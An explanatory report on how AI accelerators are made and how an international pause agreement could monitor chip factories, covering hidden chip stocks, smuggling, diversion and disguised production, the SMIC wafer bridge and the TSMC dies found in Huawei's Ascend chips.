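# Governing chip factories: declared and undeclared production of AI accelerators

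## How AI accelerators are made

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in training and running AI models. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Training one of the most capable models takes many thousands of accelerators, running in data centres for months. Production begins in a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon, and continues at several other plants before the device is finished.

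Interest in governing these factories comes largely from proposals for a pause, meaning an enforced halt to, or cap on, the development of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) under an agreement between states. As of December 2026, no such agreement is in force. No treaty limits how many accelerators a country may make, and no international body inspects the fabs or counts their output. Governments do restrict trade. For instance, the Netherlands blocks sales of the most advanced lithography machines to Chinese firms (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). But export controls are licensing rules set by individual states, and they don't provide a count of the chips that fabs make. Any further controls are only proposals. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,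 proposes stopping the production of new AI chips altogether and describes its plan as a set of first-draft ideas.

### From design to server

Nvidia designs the H100 but has no fab of its own, so it pays TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, to manufacture it. This is the usual arrangement for AI accelerators. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and has since brought out faster chips, but analysts still state computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

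According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designers start with a list of requirements, write a detailed abstract model of the circuit's logic, and then use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. They design for one manufacturing process from the start, using a process design kit from the fab that contains rules and data about what its machines can make. Moving a finished design to another company's fab means redoing much of the layout. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer. Google's first four TPU generations went into service at intervals of 27, 15 and 15 months.

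The finished layout goes to a mask shop, where beams of light or electrons write it onto photomasks, plates that work like stencils. Each mask carries the pattern for one exposure, and a leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks.

At the fab, a blank wafer of very pure silicon, 300 mm across, enters the production line. The industry calls this a wafer start and measures a fab's size in wafer starts per month. Machines then put the wafer through the same short cycle repeatedly. One deposits a thin film of material, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist with ultraviolet light, a developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. The remaining resist is removed before the next film is deposited. Between some of these cycles,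 implanters drive small amounts of other elements into the silicon to change how it conducts, and polishing machines flatten the surface.

The early cycles form the transistors, and the later ones lay metal wiring over them. Each cycle patterns the whole wafer before the next begins, so all the chips on it advance together. The process takes hundreds of steps and is almost fully automated. Inspection tools check for defects throughout, because a defect caught late has already wasted weeks of machine time. At the end, testers probe the circuits and a saw cuts the wafer into dies, rectangles that each carry one copy of the design. The yield is the share of dies that work.

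A working H100 die is no use for AI work on its own, because the processor can multiply numbers far faster than ordinary memory chips elsewhere on the circuit board can deliver them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) closes much of that gap. Memory makers stack several memory dies and join them with through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections that run through the silicon. The stacks sit beside the processor, and thousands of short wires connect them to it.

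Advanced packaging joins the processor die to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that serves only to carry signals between them. The interposer then goes onto a substrate that connects the package to a circuit board, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explains. An H100 package has six memory stacks around the processor, though Nvidia enables only five of them on most versions. Packaging can't begin until the memory is available, and a failed attempt can ruin both the processor die and the memory attached to it, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components.

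A country or company with a working fab can make dies, but it can't turn them into accelerators without HBM and a packaging line. Packaging is a constraint even for TSMC, whose chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. The stages can also take place on different continents. TSMC's Arizona fab produces wafers of Blackwell, the generation after the H100, in volume, but Tom's Hardware found that every one of those dies still crossed the Pacific for packaging and that no plant in the United States made HBM.

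The packaged chip goes through final tests, including operation at extreme temperature and voltage to remove chips that would fail early. Assemblers then mount it on a board with its power supply and cooling, and fit the boards into servers (eight to a server is common for the H100). The servers then go into data-centre racks.

An accelerator takes roughly six months to make, from wafer start to finished product. EMSNow, an electronics trade site, says processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Epoch AI assumes about 10 more weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator, for a total of 24 to 30 weeks. Testing and cutting take one to four of those weeks, and packaging, assembly and final test take about eight. EMSNow's own total is a little lower, at up to 26 weeks, because it allows only six weeks after the wafer is finished.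 Its figures cover chips in general, most of which need no HBM and much simpler packaging. ECIA, an industry association for electronic components, gives a wider range, from 12 weeks on average to more than six months. These are typical figures for a line running normally, and a new process takes longer while engineers work on its yield. If a fab stopped taking in wafers but finished those already on its line, accelerators made from them would keep being completed for about half a year.

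### Process nodes and lithography

Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into nodes, labeled, for example, 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer process, which fits more transistors into the same area and generally produces chips that do more computation per unit of electricity. According to Epoch AI, the leading accelerators of 2024 and 2025 used dies from the 3 nm and 5 nm families.

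The nanometre figure in a process's name no longer measures anything on the chip. TSMC makes its 2 nm chips with machines that resolve features of about 13 nm, and its "4 nm" process belongs to the 5 nm family. In *The chip landscape*, the OECD calls feature size "a very rough proxy" for how advanced a fab's chips are. It also found that commercial databases differ from what the companies report and from each other. One widely used database left out the 4, 5 and 7 nm processes listed on Samsung's website and included 9 and 11 nm processes that the website did not list. An agreement that set its limit in nanometres would need to define the label by something measurable, such as transistors per square millimetre.

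A fab's ability to print fine patterns depends first on the wavelength of its light. Older and cheaper machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm in the most capable models. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. According to VerWey, they generate this light by firing lasers at 50,000 tiny droplets of tin every second. Since both air and glass absorb EUV light, the machine has to steer it with near-perfect mirrors inside a vacuum chamber. One machine has about 100,000 parts, weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 shipping containers. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes EUV machines.

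The gap between the two can be put in a formula. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines) that one exposure can print is approximately

half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k is a factor that engineers can lower with better masks and illumination, though never below 0.25 for a single exposure. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33. With k at about 0.32, the formula gives 13 nm. The best DUV machines put a film of water between lens and wafer and reach an NA of 1.35, but even with k at its floor they cannot get below about 36 nm. The tightest wiring on TSMC's 7 nm process has a half-pitch of about 20 nm.

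A fab can make 7 nm chips without EUV by using multi-patterning. One method divides a dense pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches the first, then prints the second in the gaps. Another method prints a coarse set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines, leaving the film as a set of lines twice as dense. LaPedus recounts in *Foundryecosystem Report* that TSMC moved into 7 nm production in 2018 and first used EUV a year later, in a revised version called N7+. Chips from the first process were good enough for frontier AI at the time. TSMC used its 7 nm process without EUV to make Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s.

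Extra patterning passes slow production and lower yield. Each one repeats the coating, exposure, development and etching, and often deposition and cleaning as well, so the wafer spends longer on the line and the same machines finish fewer wafers a month. Each pass must also line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and the losses compound. If each of 30 extra passes spoiled 1 percent of the dies, only 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, would survive. These numbers are illustrative, because chipmakers closely guard their real yields. Finer nodes need still more passes, which reduces output and yield further. Without EUV, a fab can still make accelerators, but it makes fewer good ones from the same floor space, and they cost more.

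### What a fab contains, and what it takes to build one

The main part of a fab is its clean room, a hall of filtered air where overhead carriers move wafers between machines for lithography, deposition, etching, implanting, polishing, cleaning and inspection. Systems around it supply purified water, chemicals, gases and large amounts of steady electrical power. Some fabs have a mask shop on site.

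A chip factory's machines cost more than its building. LaPedus puts the price of a standard EUV machine at $180 million and that of the newer high-NA type, which has wider optics and prints finer lines, at $400 million. In November 2026 TSMC applied for tax relief on a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas, for chips at 2 nm or beyond. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing describes a $22.6 billion project, which includes a mask shop and $14 billion of tools and equipment, most of it budgeted for 2030. The remaining $8.6 billion is for buildings and other construction. *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵* (黃, 2026) reports that work would start in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031, though TSMC has yet to make a final investment decision.

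One leading-edge fab costs something over $20 billion, on a fair estimate for late 2026, though the total depends heavily on how many wafers a month the owner wants to start. LaPedus argues that the popular figure of $20 billion is badly out of date and offers $55 billion or more instead. His evidence is Terafab, the plant that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan in Texas, which a SpaceX filing puts at $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion if the later ones go ahead. But Terafab is a very large site built in stages, so it doesn't seem comparable to a single fab, and TSMC's later filing for a single fab comes out close to $20 billion.

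Spending more does little to shorten the time needed to bring a fab into production. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a fab usually takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, meaning to bring output and yield to the planned level. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was already complete in April 2026, with volume production due only in the second half of 2027. Build times also vary by location. The engineering firm Exyte, which builds fabs, estimates about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and crews do not build around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. All these figures assume that the manufacturing process has already been developed. When TSMC also has to develop a new node, Wei estimates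 five to seven years in total.

Existing fabs can change what they produce faster than new fabs can be built. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to support 3 nm production, and it shifts capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines as demand changes. A fab that makes phone processors this year could use the same machines to make accelerator dies next year, and satellite monitoring for new construction would not detect the switch.

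## Why a pause would have to reach the factories

A pause would have to cover both the accelerators that already exist and the ones that factories go on making. Existing accelerators sit in data centres, offices and warehouses around the world, and most of their owners bought them when nobody had to report them. New ones come out of a small number of plants, where inspectors could record each accelerator before anyone could hide it.

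The number of hidden accelerators next year equals the number hidden this year, minus those that fail or are scrapped, plus any that factories make without monitoring and any that go missing after inspectors count them.

The number of chips already hidden could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a public database that estimates the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Its compilers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attribute another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. A project to map the largest AI data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images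 has found sites that hold only 15 percent of the chips, though it didn't look for small data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the day it took effect, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Without that tracking, they would have to keep searching for as long as the pause lasted.

### The argument for factory control

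The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs. The coalition would gather all but the smallest clusters of accelerators into declared data centres and monitor the plants that make new ones. The case for including the plants comes down to four claims:

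1. Training a frontier model takes many accelerators.
2. Inspectors can check how people use accelerators only if they know where the accelerators are.
3. Production outside monitoring keeps adding accelerators in unknown places.
4. Factories outlast the chips they make, so hidden or surplus factories shorten breakout time, which is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts to cheat or withdraws.

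Training takes many accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites public estimates that Google trained an early Gemini model on 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or 49,000 to 78,000 in total. Epoch AI studied how large an American national AI project could get. It put the cost of installed power at about $8 billion and concluded that chips would be a tighter limit than electricity for some time.

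The accelerators don't all have to be in one building, though. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres train one model and exchange updates over long-distance links. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if the split raised the cost by 30 percent, a government set on cheating could afford it. The claim therefore holds for the total number of chips a project needs, but it is little guide to how big any one site must be.

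The claim is also about training, and running a finished model takes far less hardware. Small models already run on laptops. If a model that can do serious harm has spread, limiting large training runs comes too late, and governments would have to monitor far more hardware. Scher and colleagues accept this and want the halt to begin before anyone trains such a model. In August 2025 they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement is much less reliable now.

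Inspectors need to know where chips are because chip security is not yet good enough to replace visits. In principle, an accelerator could report its own location by exchanging signed messages with servers at known places, since the delay in each reply would limit how far away it could be. But an attacker who extracted the chip's private key could produce the same signatures somewhere else, and an owner could decline to install the firmware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that hold up against a capable state cheating in secret, and they saw no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. The "only" in the second claim is a little too strong, since a whistleblower or an intelligence agency could expose a forbidden training run at a site unknown to inspectors, though neither can show that no such run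 is taking place.

Chips have gone missing under export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch AI based it on two separate estimates. For one, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and adjusted for undetected cases. For the other, it estimated sales by vendors who deal in smuggled chips inside China. The two medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. The range is wide mostly because nobody can directly observe the share of smuggling that goes undetected.

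All of these chips came from known factories and disappeared after the manufacturer sold them. In one case, reporters found that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's check of the company's sites counted about 86,000. The allegation is unproven. An inspector who only counted chips as they left the factory would have missed this, which is why Scher and colleagues want to follow each chip through sale and transfer until it is installed in a declared data centre. A hidden factory would be harder to deal with. Investigators can trace smuggled chips through invoices and import records, but a covert plant supplying a covert data centre needn't leave any.

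Continuing production also matters because accelerators don't last. Scher and colleagues give them a working life of only a few years, so a hidden stock with no new supply runs down. With a steady supply it settles at a level of roughly

hidden stock = unmonitored output per year × working life in years

As an illustration, a plant that made 20,000 accelerators a year, each lasting five years, would eventually sustain a hidden stock of 100,000. A covert project could use its chips for longer than companies usually do, because companies often retire working chips when better ones come out, and a project that couldn't buy better ones would keep its old ones running.

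The claim about breakout time is the weakest of the four, at least for an agreement that leaves existing chips in service. Scher and colleagues do treat factories as a longer-lasting danger than chips. Under their draft, sales of AI chips between member states would normally go through, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. They worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. They estimate that a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain.

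But their draft keeps both. A government that withdrew could take over the declared data centres on its own territory and start training the same day, but wafers it started that day would take about six months to become accelerators. In a breakout that lasted weeks, its fabs would contribute almost nothing. They'd matter in a slower breakout, or if other states had disabled its data centres and it set out to replace them.

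### Why watching new chips is not enough

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should search for old chips as well as track new ones, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A million hidden chips can train the same model whether they are 5 percent of a world stock of 20 million or 1 percent of a stock of 100 million. They are answering the objection that production has grown so quickly that new chips will far outnumber existing ones within a few years, so governments could track only the new ones and wait for the rest to wear out. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would settle the matter, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was holding chips back.

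The danger posed by hidden chips depends on what everyone else is doing. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control new chips, locate the old ones and put both in data centres that each side can audit. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A state that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that humans lose control of its progress. The group considers that tolerable because it wants the agreement to have served its purpose within a decade or two.

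In Plan A, though, the monitored projects keep improving, and a covert project with a fraction of their computing power falls further behind. MIRI proposes a full halt that could last for decades. No legal project would be pulling ahead of a covert one during that time, so MIRI's insistence on absolute numbers fits its policy. If an agreement let monitored development continue, the hidden share of computing power would matter too.

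### Better algorithms and unused ones

The most serious objection to relying on chips at all is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If a model takes N accelerators today, the same model takes

N / 3ᵗ

accelerators after t years, for a training run of the same length. A run that needed 100,000 would need about 11,000 after two years and about 400 after five. At that rate the hidden chips that a pause could safely overlook in its first year could become a serious threat a few years later, with no new factory involved. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same research, one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. A pause might slow the trend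 by limiting experiments. Scher and Thiergart warn that it could also speed up, because finding better algorithms is intellectual work that AI systems may take over relatively early.

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered sites, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The restrictions on chip research would directly help to govern factories, since monitoring depends on chipmaking staying difficult and concentrated. An international technical body would tell states which research they must monitor and which they must ban. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method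 in the code would be evidence of banned research.

Scher and colleagues think restricting research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, though they concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Enforcement seems an equally serious problem, because an algorithm fits in a file and is easier to hide than a fab, which needs a site, power and machines that few firms can supply. The number of skilled researchers will also be a poorer guide to feasibility as AI systems do more of the research.

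Some people would put more weight on the hardware for that reason. In a forum thread about AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter preferred a version that lets algorithmic progress continue but slows it by heavily restricting the supply of computing power. The commenter guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. This approach gives the factories a bigger role than Plan A does, because they produce that supply.

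Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) argues that research nobody may use creates a further danger. Under Plan A, companies keep studying new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. The forbidden techniques accumulate, and a state or company that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once on chips it already held legally. Every other party knows this, so each has a reason to break the agreement first. The pause could therefore collapse even if inspectors had an accurate record of every chip in the world.

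Forethought's other concern is the hardware that Plan A allows to accumulate. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's hardware would therefore take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033 (5², or 25 times faster) and less than a day if it failed in 2040 (5⁴, or about 600 times faster). The factor of five is an assumption about something that has never happened, so the exact times are unreliable, but more available hardware would plausibly leave less time to respond.

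Although the essay's points about software count against relying on chip control alone, its points about hardware support controlling factories. *Plan A* deters cheating by threatening to destroy the cheating state's data centres, but Forethought points out that the state could quickly rebuild unless others destroyed its fabs too. Forethought's alternative is to ban new fabs and any growth in computing power, and let software improve slowly. It leans toward starting there, because governments could add hardware later but would be very reluctant to tear it down. However, developers would lose what may be a safer route to capable AI, through large models whose written reasoning people can read. The AI Futures Project has taken Forethought's argument seriously. In a follow-up post on further work for *Plan A*, it suggests a version that limits capabilities mainly through computing power, which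 it describes as more enforceable.

MIRI's ban on research would leave fewer unused techniques than Plan A would if states obeyed it, but a state that broke the ban would be the only one to know what it had found.

### Tracking chips, finding data centres or checking use

Scher and Thiergart advise governments against skipping the supply chain and relying on a search for the buildings where training happens, mainly because those buildings may be too small to find. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centres could supply that. The power needed for a given amount of computation also falls every year. A state could hide several such sites and train across all of them.

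Later evidence supports them on this. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but differences in cooling equipment give a reason to expect the result. A 10-megawatt site needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

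Scher and Thiergart add that most data centres have nothing to do with frontier AI. In 2024 more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to other work. That share has probably fallen since, but inspectors who started with data centres would still visit many irrelevant sites, including some that run classified government networks. Chips are closer to what an agreement would limit, and they come from fewer places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips. They would also watch data-centre construction, but they recommend tracking chips first, as does MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work.

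A chip's serial number and location don't show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on checking how chips are used. In one of its designs, a data centre's operator declares what work its chips have done. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on a separate cluster that both sides trust and compare the results. They also use power meters and other sensors to estimate the site's total computing, and check that the declared work accounts for all of it. The paper also considers security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

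This approach is attractive because permitted work could continue. States could also verify more precise rules than a limit on numbers, such as a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. But much of the technology doesn't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until much more research is done. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training typically keeps chips 40 percent busy and answering users keeps them 20 percent busy. A cheat could slow its training to 20 percent, which would look like answering users on a crude meter, and finish in twice the time.

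Checking how declared chips are used also fails to find undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues list a separate task of verifying that no one has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A power meter in a declared building can't detect either.

### What factory control adds

Even if governments could find most existing chips and check what they were doing, only factory records would give them an independent total of the chips made. Under the MIRI draft, each state would register its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. These registers would show only what owners declared. With a count from the factories, inspectors could compare the number of chips made since the agreement began with the number installed, in transit or destroyed,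 and investigate any gap. If they couldn't track a plant's output, the draft would require the plant to stop making AI chips.

Factory control would also limit how long a hidden stock of chips could last, because its owner could not replace chips that failed. If governments also held back research, the stock would gradually become less of a threat. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, the stock would become more of a threat, because chips last several years and the improvement would far more than make up for those that failed.

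If every fab in the world closed tomorrow, about 20 million AI chips would remain, plus those already on the production lines. Most of them are in data centres that host governments could order to start a training run at any time. Only checks on how chips are used would reveal a secret run, and other states would have to be willing to stop an open one.

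## Declared, diverted, undeclared and ungoverned production

A count taken at the factories covers only the factories inspectors know about and the output their owners report. Suppose an agreement requires its members to report certain fabs to a monitoring body and to say what each one makes. Accelerator production anywhere in the world then falls into one of five cases.

| Case | What happens | Does the monitoring body know about the fab? | Does it count the accelerators? |
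|---|---|---|---|
| Reported output | A declared fab makes accelerator dies and reports them | Yes | Yes |
| Diversion | A declared fab makes accelerator dies, and some leave unreported | Yes | Not the missing ones |
| Disguised production | A fab declared for phone or car chips makes accelerator dies | Yes, as something else | No |
| Undeclared fab | A member state hides a fab that it should have reported | No | No |
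| Non-member fab | A state outside the agreement makes accelerators openly | Yes | No |

Everything except the reported output is ungoverned production.

Diversion and disguised production both happen in fabs that inspectors can visit, but the owners lie about different things. An owner who diverts dies admits to making accelerators but gives a false quantity, for instance by reporting working dies as defective. An owner who disguises production can account for every wafer and still lie about what the fab printed on it. Counting wafers would help against diversion but not against disguise, so inspectors would also need a way to check the designs.

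An undeclared fab breaks a member's promise to declare its fabs. A non-member has made no such promise and can operate its fabs openly, so their output is ungoverned rather than undeclared. Other governments could estimate that output from satellite images and trade data, but better inspection methods wouldn't help, because inspectors have no right to enter. MIRI's draft treaty, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is instead meant to limit this production by restricting exports. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to any non-member. They would also need the technical body's authorisation to sell non-members other advanced chips or the machines for making those. If a member withdrew, all its declared fabs would become non-member fabs, with their machines already in place.

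The five cases also apply to other plants in the supply chain. Diverted dies still need memory and packaging, and a state could declare a fab but hide the plant that packages the fab's dies. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor HBM production, testing, packaging and assembly as well as the fabs that make processor dies.

Chips can also disappear after a manufacturer has reported them correctly, as has happened with smuggled chips. In one suspected case, which is still open, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement a criminal investigation of the Singaporean company Megaspeed.

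### Which factories would have to report

Inspectors can call a fab undeclared only if the agreement specifies which fabs must report. MIRI's draft would have the technical body monitor plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips", but leaves the definition of such a plant to an annex that is still to be written.

The draft defines an advanced computer chip as one made on a 28 nm or more advanced process. AI chips are a subset of these, so a chip made on an older process could not count as an AI chip. But the draft uses the 28 nm threshold mainly to restrict trade with non-members. It doesn't require every 28 nm fab to accept inspectors, though the annex could.

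If the annex adopted that threshold, it would cover almost any fab that could make a useful accelerator. Google's first TPU, which went into service in 2015, was a 28 nm chip, although it could only run models, not train them. Inspectors would also have phone-chip and car-chip fabs on their list before any of them switched to accelerators. The drawback is that many plants making chips for cars, cameras and internet routers would have to open their records for little apparent reason. The threshold would still miss packaging plants, which have no process node, and plants that make interposers on much older production lines.

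A narrow rule would cover only the fabs that make accelerators today. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants run. Inspectors could watch those plants very closely, but they would miss a phone-chip fab that used the same process and switched to accelerators, or a fab that made 7 nm dies with older DUV machines. Neither would have to report until it started making accelerators, and an owner who planned to cheat wouldn't report then either.

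The line also affects what inspectors can conclude when they find an unlisted fab. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that an unreported nuclear site is strong evidence of other secret activity if the state had a duty to report it, but much weaker evidence otherwise. Under a broad rule, a 5 nm fab's absence from the list would itself be a violation, whereas a narrow rule would allow it unless the fab made accelerators, which inspectors would have to prove.

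That is a good reason to require reports from many fabs but inspect only a few closely. Nuclear inspectors treat uranium mines in a similar way. States that have accepted the stricter form of inspection must report their mines, but inspectors visit them only occasionally and do not audit their accounts.

American export rules put the line in between. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a January 2025 rule that starts with all processor chips made at 16/14 nm or below. Exporters must either get a trusted party to vouch for what each chip can do or apply for a licence. The rule then uses transistor count to help decide which chips to control, with a limit of roughly 30 to 40 billion depending on the date and whether the chip has HBM. This is narrower than a 28 nm cutoff, but it still catches many chips that have nothing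 to do with AI.

Any export-control limit set in nanometres gives companies a reason to relabel their processes. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report on Chinese evasion of export controls, describes how the memory maker CXMT escaped one. Its process had a half-pitch of 18 nm, which brought it under American controls in 2022. In 2023 the United States changed how it calculated half-pitch, which put the same process just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the node, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

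It is also hard to define an AI chip. The draft's definition covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and includes neural processing units, which many phones contain. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no clear line, and propose monitoring any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. That threshold works in a data centre, but an inspector at a fab can't use it to decide which chips to count, because the fab's owner can't know how buyers will group them.

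Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could easily tell today's accelerators from phone chips because accelerators have large amounts of HBM and circuits for matrix multiplication. That is probably right at a packaging plant. But dies at the fab don't have HBM attached yet, and gaming graphics chips have matrix circuits too, so inspectors there would have to judge a die from its layout.

### The SMIC wafer bridge

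SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has two fabs joined by what Patel and colleagues call a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. They write that the two buildings operate as a single fab with one continuous clean room, although American trade rules treat them as separate. One building works on advanced AI processors and is on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. SMIC says the other runs only older processes, so that building can import foreign chipmaking equipment, except for a few tools, such as EUV machines, that no Chinese fab may buy.

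Patel and colleagues plainly think the buildings share equipment, but their evidence is the layout. The bridge makes sharing easy and gives SMIC an obvious reason to put new machines in the unrestricted building, although it does not prove that a restricted wafer ever crossed.

The American rules limit the machines that go into a fab, and a monitoring body would count the dies that come out, so both depend on how the fab's boundary is defined. Suppose an agreement covered only the advanced building. SMIC could start wafers next door, send them over the bridge for the layers that need the best machines, and bring them back to finish and ship. Inspectors at the advanced building would see no accelerator dies leave. If SMIC had declared the second building as a fab for older chips, this would be disguised production. If the agreement hadn't required SMIC to declare that building, it might be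 unclear which rule SMIC had broken.

One remedy is to define a facility by the movement of wafers. Buildings that exchange unfinished wafers would count as one site, whatever their owners call them, and inspectors would check what crossed the outer boundary. Fabs can exchange wafers without a bridge, though, because a truck can carry them in sealed containers. Patel and colleagues found the same pairing of restricted and unrestricted fabs on neighbouring plots elsewhere, including among the fabs linked to Huawei. They conclude that the United States should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that it can't control how a machine is used once it enters the country. The equivalent for a monitoring body would be to require reports from every capable fab in a member state, which is another argument for a broad line.

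### TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's best-known AI accelerators. The company has been on the Entity List for years, and TSMC needs an American licence to make chips for it. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights examined an Ascend 910B and found that TSMC, not SMIC, had made its processor die, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

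TSMC had supplied a matching die to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot, relaying a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, says Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which presented it to TSMC as its own. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. Sophgo denies any business relationship with Huawei and says it gave TSMC evidence that it has none.

The amount was much larger than it first seemed. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote of thousands of wafers, which they called a low volume compared with SMIC's own production of the 910B. American officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips to the matching design over several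 years, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. If each wafer gave about 100 working dies, 2 million dies would take around 20,000 wafers.

Neither of the higher figures is an audited count. The officials described how many dies Huawei held, while Heim estimated how many TSMC had made. Some headlines also misreported the dies as finished accelerators. The newer Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs, and fewer after packaging losses.

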